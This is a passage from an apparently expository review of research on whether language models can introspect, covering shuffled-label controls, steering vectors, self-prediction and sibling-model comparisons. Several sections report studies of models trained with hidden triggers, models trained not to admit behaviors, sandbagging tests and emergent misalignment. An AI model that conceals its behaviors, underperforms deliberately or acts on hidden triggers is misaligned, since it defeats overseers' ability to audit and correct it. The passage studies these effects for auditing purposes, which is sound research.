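Plunkett and colleagues drew their weights independently, so shuffling within reports and shuffling across shoppers would have nearly the same effect. The choice between them matters more for native dispositions, which often follow a pattern, such as a strong preference for low prices.

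Shuffling the answers can leave many of them correct. If researchers shuffle five weights at random, one stays in place on average, and the shuffled weights still correlate .20 with the correct ones. Researchers should instead choose an order that moves every weight. With yes/no questions, if 95% of the correct answers are "no", about 90% of the shuffled answers are still right. Zeng and colleagues balanced Llama's training answers to a 42.5/57.5 split, so a shuffle would leave only about 51% correct.

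Suppose researchers ran this control on the condo experiment, where training on correct answers raised the correlation from .54 to .74. If training on shuffled answers raised it to .64, format and scale could account for at least half of the gain. If the correlation reached .74, the gain wouldn't have depended on the answers being correct. Even that result wouldn't rule out introspection. Shuffled answers contain no information about Macbeth, so the model must already have had its knowledge about him, and introspection is one possible source of that knowledge.

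A result of .54 or less would be harder to interpret. It might mean that the model needs correct examples to learn to draw on its preferences. Or the shuffled answers may have taught it the format but also taught it to ignore what it had learned, since nothing it had learned about a shopper predicted the answer. Researchers could instead train the model on prompts that state a new shopper's weights and ask it to report them. This would teach the format, the scale and the meaning of a negative weight without rewarding the model for ignoring what it had learned.

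Random labels have a longer history in machine learning. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that image classifiers could learn random labels for their training images almost perfectly, though this didn't help them classify new images. A high score on the training reports is therefore no evidence of self-knowledge. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang used random labels to test probes. They gave each word an arbitrary label, trained a probe to predict it, and subtracted the probe's accuracy from its accuracy on a real task, such as identifying parts of speech. A small difference suggests that the probe may have done well on the real task by memorizing. Sewon Min and colleagues found in 2022 that labeled examples in a prompt often help a language model almost as much when the labels are random, largely because they still show it the format and the possible answers. (Singh and colleagues'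 shuffled moral labels were a related control, but they changed which internal state the model had to report.)

Pres and colleagues did not run a shuffled-label control on their self-reports. Neither Zeng and colleagues nor Shenoy and colleagues describe one in the main text of their papers. Plunkett and colleagues compared their report-trained models with the same models before report training, not with models trained on shuffled reports.

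Some of these studies have controls that serve part of the purpose of a shuffled-label control. In one of Pres and colleagues' comparisons, a judge rewarded Llama's rules without seeing its responses. This could teach the model to write specific, plausible rules, but not to match them to its sampled behavior. Its consistency score reached .42, compared with .84 after explanation training, so access to the behavior during training apparently mattered. Cross-prediction is also related to shuffling answers across models, but it trains a different model on the original model's correct answers. Shuffling would instead train Llama on Qwen's answers and test what Llama says about itself.

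### Different answers to the same question

The best argument against the template explanation is that a single introspection adapter led different models to give different correct answers to the same question, whereas a template would produce the same answer each time. If an adapter picked one of the 682 training models and gave its description, it would correctly describe a training model 0.15% of the time. If it could also identify which of the eight categories the model belonged to, it would be correct about 1.2% of the time.

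The second stage of training also made the adapters less likely to give the same answer for every model. An adapter whose output did not depend on the model could not learn to prefer the correct description to descriptions of unrelated behaviors for models outside its training set.

However, an adapter could combine limited information about the model with a template. For example, it might detect only that fine-tuning has made a model harmful in some way, then describe a typical harmful behavior from its own training set. Different models would get different answers, some correct, but the details would be guesses. Many of the adapters' false reports described behaviors from the training set, which suggests that the adapters sometimes fill in details this way.

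Researchers can estimate how often such guesses would succeed by comparing each model's report with the behavior of other models, which requires no new training. If a judge accepts 10% of these mismatched pairs, a 10% success rate on the correctly matched pairs is no evidence of specific self-knowledge. Shenoy and colleagues did something similar in their sandbagging test by counting how often models that didn't sandbag claimed that they did. A full shuffled-label control would train a new adapter on models paired with other models' descriptions, then test it on models not used in training.

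The reply is weaker for Zeng and colleagues' models. Qwen and GPT-OSS each predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. A single shared template can't explain that result, but the pattern did not appear between Qwen and Llama.

In the condo experiment, the random weights count against a template, but different answers about different shoppers don't by themselves. A template could help only by improving how the model reports information it already has, which could explain the rise from .54 to .74 but not the original .54.

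## Self-descriptions stored during fine-tuning

A stored self-description could explain the correlation of .54 that GPT-4o reached before any report training, which a reporting template cannot explain. While learning to choose condos for Macbeth, the model may also have learned his preferences as a fact. It could then retrieve that fact as it would retrieve the capital of Peru, without using any information about how it chooses.

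Plunkett and colleagues concede this possibility. The model would have had to work out the description from Macbeth's choices during training, and other experiments show that language models can do this.

### Models that describe what they learned

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) gave the best-known demonstration in *Tell Me About Yourself*. They fine-tuned models on examples of a behavior without describing it, then asked the models about themselves with no examples in the prompt. Some models learned to prefer gambles, such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one, from examples that did not label either option as risky (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*). Others learned to write code with security holes, or to play Make Me Say, a game in which the model tries to get an unsuspecting person to say a target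 word, such as "ring", without using the word itself.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* quotes an exchange in which a model trained on gambles was asked how it would describe its predisposition when choosing between two lotteries and answered "Risk-seeking". A model trained on insecure code could describe its own code as insecure.

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the three experiments with openly available Gemma and Qwen models. They asked the models to rate their appetite for risk from 0 to 100, to say whether their code was vulnerable, or to define the word they wanted the user to say. The table shows the share of answers they classified as self-aware. The first row is for ordinary fine-tuning with an adapter on every layer, and the other rows are for much smaller changes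 to the model.

| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | Target word "ring" | Target word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter on every layer | 1.00 | .82 | .72 | .68 |
| Smallest possible adapter on one layer | 1.00 | .85 | .66 | .56 |
| Fixed vector extracted from the small adapter | 1.00 | .76 | .64 | .53 |
| Fixed vector trained from scratch | 1.00 | .87 | .66 | .61 |

These figures measure only what the models said, not how they behaved. A model with a general inclination to say "risk" or "ring" would also do well on some of the questions, such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and one that asks for a movie title containing the target word. The sample questions that Bozoukov and colleagues print are all about the model itself, so they cannot show whether it would also call a typical bank manager risk-seeking. If it did, its description of itself as risk-seeking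 would contain little information about the model.

One comparison shows that the effect is specific to the behavior, and that the vectors did not simply make the model claim whatever the question suggested. When the researchers added a vector from the risk experiment and asked about code, only 18% to 22% of the answers counted as self-aware. When they added a vector from the code experiment and asked about risk, the figure was 10% or 11%.

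### Rules that no example states

Researchers call it out-of-context reasoning when a model draws a conclusion from its training data and later uses it without having that data in its prompt. In the inductive form, no single example contains the conclusion, so the model has to combine information from many examples.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024), for example, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between known cities and "City 50337", a code name for Paris. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometers away, so that no nearby city would reveal the answer. The model could then say which country City 50337 was in and what people commonly eat there. In other experiments, models trained only on a function's inputs and outputs could define the function, and models trained only on the results of coin flips could say whether the coin was biased.

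The researchers checked that models were not just giving popular answers, for instance by comparing how often a model gave a function's correct definition with how often it gave that same definition when asked about the other functions.

A model that identifies City 50337 has learned a fact about a name, which nobody would call introspection. A model could learn a fact about "I" or "Macbeth" in the same way. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) classes the self-reports in Betley and colleagues' experiments and the identification of City 50337 as examples of one ability. If so, a general account of how models learn facts from scattered evidence would cover both, without a special account of self-knowledge.

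*Connecting the Dots* argues that GPT-3.5 probably learned the identity of City 50337 during fine-tuning, rather than recalling several distances and working out the city when asked. With up to 200 training examples in its prompt, the model did worse than after fine-tuning and essentially failed to identify the cities. If it could not combine examples in its prompt, it probably was not combining remembered ones in a single forward pass. This argument is weaker for more capable models, since GPT-4 did better with examples in its prompt in the researchers' preliminary tests.

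The city experiment also used much more data, so it does not establish that fine-tuning on 50 choices would store a description of Macbeth's taste. GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned on 5,045 examples for each mystery place, while GPT-4o was fine-tuned on 50 choices for each shopper. However, GPT-4o may learn from fewer examples, and a rough sense of Macbeth's taste is enough for a correlation of .54.

### One vector for the behavior and the report

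Wang and colleagues found a simple mechanism for some of this learning. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on risky or safe choices using an adapter on one layer, then recorded what the adapter added to the model's internal activity as the model processed different texts, including an account of the Battle of Trafalgar. The adapter almost always shifted the activity along the same line, although it could have added something different at every word.

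This suggested that the adapter worked much like steering, in which researchers add a fixed vector to a model's activity. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a vector from scratch, using only the choices, and added it at the last position before the model's answer. The vector made the model describe its attitude to risk at least as accurately as fine-tuning had. They also extracted a vector from the safety-trained adapter and found the ten words closest to it, which included "cautious", "lowering" and "cautions", but also the unrelated word "clarinet".

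One hypothesis is that the model already represents riskiness, and that many parts of the network use this representation. Shifting the model toward riskiness would then be an efficient way to fit thousands of risky choices, because a single change improves performance on all of them. The same change would also affect what the model says about itself, so training would not need to store the sentence "I am risk-seeking" anywhere.

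Bozoukov and colleagues' results extend this to insecure code and, less completely, to the word game. The fixed vectors in their table did about as well as the adapters. But the vectors for risk and for insecure code had little in common, with cosine similarities between −.27 and .19, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. At least 92% of the answers about risk were still self-aware after the part of a risk vector that overlapped with a code vector was removed.

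Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that self-awareness is specific to each domain. A simpler interpretation is that the vectors represent risk and insecure code rather than self-awareness, in which case we would not expect them to overlap. A general ability to consult one's own dispositions could still exist in parts of the network that did not need to change during fine-tuning, and these experiments would not reveal it.

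### Side effect or dependence

Researchers interpret the shared vector differently. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* says Wang and colleagues' result suggests that awareness of a learned tendency comes at least partly from an introspective mechanism, like the one that lets some models notice concepts that researchers have inserted into their activity. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) suggests more tentatively that the two abilities may be related.

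*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) makes this connection less convincing. In the models studied, the mechanism that responded to an inserted concept seemed to detect that something was unusual, but not what it was. Such a mechanism could not by itself let a model recognize that it was risk-seeking rather than, say, careless. The content of the answer would have to come from somewhere else, and steered models already tend to talk about the concept researchers steer them toward.

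On the side-effect reading, the vector causes the behavior and the report separately. Suppose a drug makes people gamble and also makes the word "risk" come to mind. When asked to describe themselves, they correctly say "risk-taker", but they would have said so even if something had kept them from gambling.

The opposing reading is that the vector is the disposition, or at least the part of it inside the model, so a report that depends on the vector also depends on the disposition. This is partly reasonable, since something inside the model must make it take risks. But if a disposition is a stable tendency in what the model does, other things can change that tendency without changing the vector. The two readings predict different self-reports when that happens.

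Learned triggers provide some evidence for the side-effect reading. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. It learned this almost perfectly, but it was less accurate than the untrained model when asked whether its behavior depended on a trigger. If self-reports draw on the disposition itself, the model should have been able to report one it had learned so well. The failure is less surprising if self-reports are a side effect of a push toward a concept, because no simple concept corresponds to "risky, but only after a trigger". Betley and colleagues had obtained better reports of triggers, so the failure may be specific to this model or method. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites the weakness with triggers and uses the same kind of trace in the model's activity to train more reliable self-reports.

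### Changing the behavior or the description

Researchers can distinguish retrieval of a stored self-description from access to the model's current state by changing either the behavior or the description and checking whether the other changes too. The table compares the predictions of three accounts.

| Test | The description is stored separately | One vector causes both | The report depends on the disposition |
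|---|---|---|---|
| Train the behavior away | Report can persist | Report fades too | Report fades too |
| Change the description alone | Behavior stays | Hard to do without changing the behavior | Behavior stays |
| Change the behavior without changing the vector or the description | Report stays the same | Report stays the same | Report changes |

Only the last test distinguishes a self-description that depends on the disposition from one that is a side effect. It is also the hardest to run, because any new training that changes the behavior may change the description too.

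In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. Such training can make a model harmful in unrelated ways, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then trained the harmful behavior away by fine-tuning the same models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they measured how harmful the models' responses were and asked the models to describe themselves. For instance, the models had to choose between "good" and "evil", give a number, or answer an unrelated question in whichever of two languages stood for the trait that applied to them. Scores run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

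| Training data | Measure | After harmful training | After corrective training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Harmfulness of responses | .71 | .43 |
| Trivia | Self-assessed harmfulness | .62 | .14 |
| Code | Harmfulness of responses | .39 | .24 |
| Code | Self-assessed harmfulness | .36 | .23 |

The corrective training consisted only of ordinary correct answers and secure code, yet afterward the models described themselves as less harmful. This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning stores a self-description that stays the same when behavior changes. It does not favor the view that self-descriptions depend on behavior over the view that a shared vector produces both, since the corrective training could have reversed that vector.

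In the trivia models, the self-reports improved much more than the behavior did. The researchers found that in the two smaller models, self-assessed harmfulness fell after corrective training while the responses remained more harmful. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which gives each prompt the harmfulness score of the worst of ten responses. If every response is either harmful or harmless and all prompts are equally risky, a rough new calculation converts scores of .71 and .43 to about 12% and 5–6% of individual responses. Harmful responses therefore fell by about half, while self-assessed harmfulness fell by more than three quarters. The remaining difference suggests that the reports did not depend on the behavior alone.

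Harmfulness is also a flawed test case, since a model that has learned to act like a villain may call itself evil because villains say that. Its self-report would then be another instance of the behavior, so the two would change together even if the model had no knowledge of itself. Attitudes to risk are a better test case in this respect, because describing yourself as risk-seeking does not involve taking a risk.

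The AuditBench models kept their behavior after learning not to admit it, and most could still describe it at least once when given Shenoy and colleagues' introspection adapter. So training can block a report without removing the behavior or, apparently, the information needed to report it. The result does not show whether the adapter recovered a stored description or produced a new one from the model's disposition to behave that way.

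Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, came closest to changing the behavior alone. They steered four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with vectors from different sources and measured how much risk the models took in two games, one where they turned over cards and one where they inflated a balloon. They also gave the models two questionnaires, one on general personality and one on willingness to take specific risks. The table gives the median effect of each kind of vector, measured in standard deviations of the effects of random vectors. They counted an effect as real if it was larger than 3.5.

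| Source of the vector | Effect on choices | Effect on self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own choices in a game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-taking people | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |

Vectors that strongly changed what the models did barely changed what they said, and vectors based on descriptions did the opposite. Instructions affected both, but after the researchers removed superficial cues, such as a general preference for larger numbers, only 32% of the instructions' effect on choices remained. Combining two vectors with opposite aims made a model claim to be more cautious while it took more risks, or the reverse, in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model.

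These results are weaker evidence than they seem against the view that self-reports depend on dispositions, because the vectors based on choices were very narrow. On average, they kept only 7% of their effect in the other game, so they may have encoded something like "turn over more cards". Turning over more cards should not lead even a perfectly introspective model to claim to be a daring investor. A fairer test would be to ask the model how many cards it usually turns over.

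The narrowness may also explain why Wang and colleagues got a different result. They trained their vector on risky choices in many scenarios, and a general push toward riskiness fits them all well. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can strengthen a link between behavior and self-report that is weak in the original model. If so, a model's accurate reports of dispositions instilled by fine-tuning are poor evidence that it can report the ones it already had.

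Self-prediction experiments give mixed results on whether a model's self-reports change when its behavior does. In Binder and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's reports mostly matched its new behavior, whereas in *Strangers to Themselves* Qwen's reports still fit its old behavior better. The first result suggests that the model has access to its current behavior, and the second that it remembers an earlier description of itself, but the tasks were so different that both interpretations could be right.

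Nobody seems to have tested the condo preferences by reversing one and tracking the choices and reports throughout training. Researchers could, for example, train the model on new examples of Macbeth's choices that reverse his taste for high ceilings. If the choices changed well before the model's reports did, the reports probably came from a stored description. If both changed together, they could still have a shared cause, so researchers would also need to alter the choices without training, for example by steering the model only while it chooses between condos. Even that would not be conclusive, because a model that accurately reports its unsteered state should not change its report.

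### Where a description of native dispositions could come from

The stored-description account less easily explains native dispositions, such as GPT-4o's idea of what cereal Jean Valjean would buy, because the experimenters did not train them into the model. Report training could have made the model better at retrieving descriptions it already had, but those descriptions would have to come from another source.

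Ordinary training text is one possible source of stored self-descriptions. It contains plenty about Valjean, though few minor details of his life, and plenty about AI assistants. A developer's own training is another possible source. Suppose a company trains an assistant on careful answers and also on statements that it is careful. The experimenter would count carefulness as native, but the model would have a stored description of it, just as models did for risk-seeking in Betley and colleagues' experiments. Companies have an obvious reason to train models on descriptions of traits they care about, such as honesty and caution, but much less reason to do so for a tendency to say "yes" or to prefer the first of two options.

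This suggests that stored descriptions of native traits would reflect what the developer intended, and would be accurate only where training worked. Self-reports of native traits do often seem to be inaccurate. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared how much models agreed with statements about themselves to how they behaved in scenarios based on those statements, and found that the self-reports predicted behavior poorly. But a mismatch is not always a mistake, since a model that generally recommends considering the other person's perspective may rightly advise against it when that person's view is harmful.

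Shenoy and colleagues' adapters could sometimes report behaviors that the starting model already had. This result does not rule out the stored-description account, because researchers had trained the two tested behaviors into the starting model, and that earlier training could have stored a description of them.

To avoid this problem, researchers could choose a native disposition that developers are unlikely to have described and that common sense does not predict, such as how strongly a model favors the first hotel in a list when choosing between hotels. They could train the model to report other dispositions, check that it now reports this one accurately, and then reverse the disposition using examples that never mention it. An accurate report before the reversal would be hard to attribute to stored text, and an accurate report afterwards would show that the report had changed with the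 behavior. Because the reversal training could also store a new description, the first report would be better evidence against this account.

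## Whether a model knows more about itself than a comparable outsider

Defenders and critics of introspection first disagree about whether a model can predict itself better than an outsider can. Binder and colleagues found that Llama and GPT-4o each predicted itself better than the other could. Critics object that the two models were badly matched because they come from different companies and were trained on different text. GPT-4o may predict Llama poorly only because the two are so different, and a model with training closer to Llama's might do better.

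GPT-4o, which at least shares a developer with GPT-4, also predicted GPT-4 less accurately than GPT-4 predicted itself. But the public can't measure how similar the two models are internally, and a fair test needs an outsider whose similarity to the model is known.

### Grammar judgments and near-identical models

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, ran such a test on 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, without training them in self-report. They compared each model's statements about pieces of text with the probabilities it assigned to that text. Anyone can compute these probabilities for an open model.

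The grammar task used 1,048 pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and the same sentence with "is". The model's own preference is

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

which is positive when the model is more likely to produce the first sentence. The researchers also asked the model eight kinds of question, including which sentence was grammatical and which it was more likely to produce. They calculated its stated preference, ΔMeta, from the probabilities of its possible answers. When a question offered a choice between two sentences, they asked it in both orders, so that a general liking for answer "1" would cancel out.

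In the word-prediction task, models chose between two possible final words for a piece of text. The task used 1,000 items each from Wikipedia, recent news, nonsense sentences and random strings of words. The last two kinds have no correct answer, so a model cannot match its own probabilities on them just by knowing English.

The models did well at grammar by either measure, but the two measures often picked different sentences. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only about .25. If each measure picked the grammatical sentence 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% of pairs by chance, and a kappa of .25 would mean they agreed on only 86.5%. On the 294 pairs that produced some disagreement, the correlation between a model's stated preferences and its own probabilities never exceeded .25.

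The researchers then correlated each model's stated preferences with every other model's probabilities. The correlation was stronger when the two models assigned similar probabilities. After the researchers adjusted for this similarity, a model's stated preferences correlated no more strongly with its own probabilities than with those of other models. The same was true among models with at least 70 billion parameters.

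The study's closest comparison used OLMo models, some of which were trained on the same text in a different order. The table shows how well an OLMo model's statements fit the other OLMo models' probabilities, and how much better they fit its own.

| Test | Correlation with other OLMo models' probabilities | Extra correlation with its own |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, pairs with disagreement | .145 | −.011 |
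| Grammar, all pairs | .362 | .001 |
| Wikipedia | .354 | .007 |
| News | .395 | .003 |
| Nonsense | .155 | .006 |
| Random words | .180 | .008 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Song, Mahowald and Hu object that Binder and colleagues gave Llama and GPT-4o the same training data but did not control for how similar the two models were to begin with. If a model's statements describe a very similar model as well as they describe the model itself, a larger gap between Llama and GPT-4o may only show how different those two models are.

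### What a tie between siblings can show

As in the human studies, a tie does not rule out introspection. A new calculation shows how small an introspecting model's advantage over a very similar sibling might be. Suppose a model's statements draw on its own probabilities and correlate with them at *r*, and its sibling's probabilities correlate with its own at *ρ*. If the statements fit the sibling only because of that resemblance, they will correlate with the sibling's probabilities at *rρ*, so the model's advantage will be *r*(1 − *ρ*). With *r* = .16 and *ρ* = .95, the advantage is .008, about what the table shows for nonsense and random words. For Wikipedia and news, the same *ρ* predicts about .02, more than the researchers found, but siblings probably agree more closely on ordinary text. The value of .95 is an assumption, but the results could fit weak introspection about as well as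 no introspection.

The low correlation between a model's statements and its own probabilities is stronger evidence against self-knowledge, because it doesn't depend on the choice of outsider. Some mismatch is understandable, since a sentence's probability depends on how common its words are, which a model should ignore when asked about grammar. But the researchers also asked which sentence the model was more likely to produce, which is a question about probability.

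Song, Mahowald and Hu acknowledge that other models or settings might give a positive result. Binder and colleagues needed fine-tuning to get strong results, so models without it may have information about themselves that they can't report.

### Learning to explain oneself

In one task in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Belinda Li, Zifan Carl Guo and colleagues trained models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B. A feature is a direction in a model's internal activity that tends to appear with one kind of text, such as the names of cities. The researchers inserted each feature into the explaining model's input as if it were a word, and the model had to say what the feature represented.

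Llama needed much less data than Qwen3-8B to learn this. With 1,024 training features per layer, 0.8% of the total, Llama reached 71% of its final score and Qwen reached 35% of its own, or about 54 and 25 points out of 100. But close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B did just as well in the final results. A judge model assigned the description scores. The last column shows how well descriptions of the model's whole internal state predicted where that activity would occur.

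| Model explaining Llama-3.1-8B | Similarity of internal activity | Description score | Correlation for whole states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | itself | 76.2 | .50 |
| Llama-3-8B (its predecessor) | 96.6% | 77.0 | .49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (its chat version) | 85.3% | 77.1 | .47 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with pretrained translation | 21.5% | 74.1 | .34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | .21 |

Gemma-2-9B's chat version described Gemma-2-9B much better than Gemma-2-9B described itself (57.1 against 43.5), while Llama scored 34.5 on the same target. Even the scores in the first row of the table come, in a sense, from a closely related model, because the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Llama to describe the unchanged original.

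These results suggest that the advantage comes largely from a shared internal representation. Llama's features are already in a form that Llama can use, whereas Qwen has to learn to translate them. When the researchers gave Llama-3.1-70B a head start on the translation, its score rose from 63.9 to 74.1.

Defenders of introspection can reply that this code is an advantage rather than a flaw in the experiment. In her essay on introspective interpretability, Li argues that a model explaining itself can reuse mechanisms it already has, while an outsider must first learn to approximate them. She treats privileged access as a matter of degree, so an explainer that shares a model's architecture or starting parameters already has some. On that view, we should expect siblings to do well.

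This reply is adequate for practical purposes, since a developer who wants an explanation of a model always has the model available, but it gives less support to the claim that models monitor themselves. In the feature task, the model interprets a vector that someone has put in its input. This is more like understanding a word in one's own dialect than noticing one's own state, because another speaker of the dialect would understand the word equally well.

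The other two tasks provide better evidence. In one, the model had to predict how its output would change if researchers replaced part of its internal activity with activity from another prompt. In the other, it had to predict how its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint such as "The answer is B" were removed. The table shows the percentage of predictions that were exactly right.

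| Model being explained | Explainer | Replaced activity | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7 | 56.7 |

Each model explained itself better than the other model explained it, so a difference in general ability cannot account for the pattern. Translation cannot explain all of it either, because Qwen still scored 59.9 on the first task when trained without seeing the replacement activity, more than Llama scored with it. The hint task involved only text, but Qwen could have succeeded there through self-simulation, by working out its own answer while ignoring the hint. These comparisons did not include a sibling model, so we cannot tell how much of the advantage would remain against a closer match.

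*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such advantage with Qwen3-8B and the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. Each model learned to judge yes/no claims about its own behavior or the other model's, using labels from experiments that changed the prompt. Each judged claims about the other as well as the other judged claims about itself, even though the two models come from different families.

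### The temperature dispute

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Iulia Comșa and Murray Shanahan asked Google's Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its own temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, Gemini wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low", while at a high temperature it wrote about relentless hordes and quivering scents and answered "high".

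Comșa and Shanahan count these correct answers as minimal introspection, because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence affected the report. They reject Gemini's claim that it read its poem aloud several times while revising it. Gemini was most likely imitating human writers. Their temperature examples illustrate a concept rather than measure accuracy, and they note that Gemini was sometimes wrong. They concede that a different model could take over a conversation and continue as if it had written the earlier text. To reduce this problem, they had Gemini write and judge the sentence in a single response.

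In the paper that proposed the equal-cost standard for introspection, Song, Lederman and colleagues tested the example on two GPT and two Gemini models at 21 temperature settings between 0 and 2. They asked for factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). Whatever the actual temperature, the models nearly always said it was high after writing a crazy sentence and low after writing a factual one.

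The researchers then compared each writer's verdict with verdicts from other models that saw the prompt and the sentence. The writer was no more accurate than the others. A third party could therefore judge just as accurately without using more computation, so the reports did not meet the standard.

But both the writers and the outsiders did no better than random guessing. Aoki and colleagues describe the study as showing that an outside model can infer the temperature, which overstates the outsiders' success. The tie is good evidence that these models did not know their own temperature, but it doesn't help much in judging whether an outsider could match a model that did.

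In principle, a model could know more than the style of its sentence reveals. At temperature *T*, the chance of choosing a word is proportional to *p*^(1/*T*), where *p* is its probability at temperature 1. If the model gives one word a probability of .9 and an alternative .1, it will choose the alternative about 1% of the time at temperature 0.5 and 19% of the time at 1.5. Over 15 such choices, it would pick about 0.2 unlikely words at the low setting and nearly 3 at the high one. A model that compared its words with the probabilities it had just computed could often tell the settings apart, even if it had been told to write something crazy.

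Other models would be less accurate at counting the words that were unlikely for the model that wrote the sentence, because their probabilities differ. But a third party with a copy of that model could run the sentence through it and count those words, and reading a sentence takes no more computation than writing it. So if the third party may use a copy, even this form of self-monitoring would fail a standard that requires a model to outperform a third party using the same amount of computation.

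### Introspect-Bench

The best positive evidence from untrained models is Introspect-Bench, which Naphade and colleagues built from 796 items in four tasks. In two tasks, a model predicts a particular word of its answer, such as the third, or how it will resolve an ethical dilemma after reasoning step by step. In the other two, it identifies which of several similar prompts produced a response, or writes clues to a secret word for a fresh copy of itself to guess. Nearly all the tested models scored above 90% on the clues, so that task does little to distinguish them.

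On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (*p* = .021). The comparison did not control for similarity between models, and most of the outsiders came from other families. The outsiders also had no training on the target's past behavior, whereas Binder and colleagues had given theirs thousands of examples. The result therefore shows only that the models had information about themselves that these outsiders lacked.

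The ethical dilemmas were meant to test something deeper than the model's next words. GPT-5.2 gave the probability that it would choose each option in three ways: immediately, after reasoning, and as a prediction of what it would say after reasoning. The researchers measured how far the first and third answers were from the second with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = *p*_A ln(*p*_A/*q*_A) + *p*_B ln(*p*_B/*q*_B),

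where *p* gives the probabilities after reasoning and *q* those in the other answer. It is zero when the two answers match. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned answers than its immediate answers were, which the researchers took as evidence that it has access to its own long-term behavior.

This measure heavily penalizes overconfidence, so a model could improve its score just by becoming more cautious. If its immediate answer is 95% for option A and its reasoned answer is 70%, the divergence is .32. If it predicted 50% for every dilemma, which requires no self-knowledge, the divergence here would be .08. Caution may have been a particularly good strategy because the researchers had selected dilemmas on which other models disagreed. Comparing the predictions with a constant answer of 50% would show whether GPT-5.2 knew anything about particular dilemmas.

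In Qwen3-32B, Naphade and colleagues traced part of a similar shift to one late layer, which spread its attention more widely over the prompt when the model was predicting its reasoned answer. They suggest that wider attention makes the model analyze the dilemma more broadly. A model that analyzes a dilemma more carefully will probably come closer to its reasoned answer without using any knowledge of itself. One test would be to ask Qwen to predict another model's reasoned answer. If its attention spread just as widely, the mechanism would not be specific to self-prediction.

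### Why the results conflict

| Study | What the model reports | Trained to report? | Outsiders | Better than outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Properties of single short answers | Yes | Different models with the same records | Yes |
| Song, Mahowald and Hu | Preferences between sentences or words | No | From near-twins to other families | No |
| Song, Lederman and colleagues | Temperature | No | Models from two companies | No |
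| Naphade and colleagues | Four kinds of prediction | No | Mostly other families, without records | Yes |
| Li, Guo and colleagues | Descriptions of features | Yes | Close relatives | No |
| Li, Guo and colleagues | All three tasks | Yes | Another family | Yes |
| *Would this change your answer?* | Yes/no claims about behavior | Yes | Another family | No |

Much of the conflict disappears once we account for how close each outsider was to the model. In these experiments, the model never clearly beat a close relative, and it had an advantage only over more distant models or models whose closeness nobody measured. But distance does not guarantee an advantage, since the temperature study and *Would this change your answer?* both used distant outsiders and found none.

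The kind of report also matters. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models may predict a single answer more easily than a rate across many answers. A negative result from a model that hasn't been trained for the task may mean only that it hasn't learned to use the information it has about itself. Training can teach it to do so, but may also teach it facts that an outsider could learn from the same data.

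### A fairer outsider

Definitions of privileged access differ on what an outsider may do. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) limits the outsider to analyzing the model's behavior, while Li would also let the outsider run the model.

The fairest outsider for testing whether a model uses information specific to itself is a sibling from the same base model, with the same records, report training and computation. Researchers could start with two OLMo models, A and B, that learned from the same text in different orders. They would measure both models' habits, select the ones that clearly differ, and measure those again to check that the differences were not due to chance. If the two models shared a habit, B could describe A correctly just by describing itself.

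Both siblings would then study the same records of A's behavior and answer questions about "Model A", because the word "you" could push B toward describing itself. A second pair of copies would do the same with B's behavior. If each sibling described its own behavior better than the other sibling described it, neither the records nor a difference in ability could easily explain the result. The researchers would also have to check that the training had not changed the siblings' habits. An advantage in self-description would show privileged access, but not whether the model monitored a state or simulated a choice.

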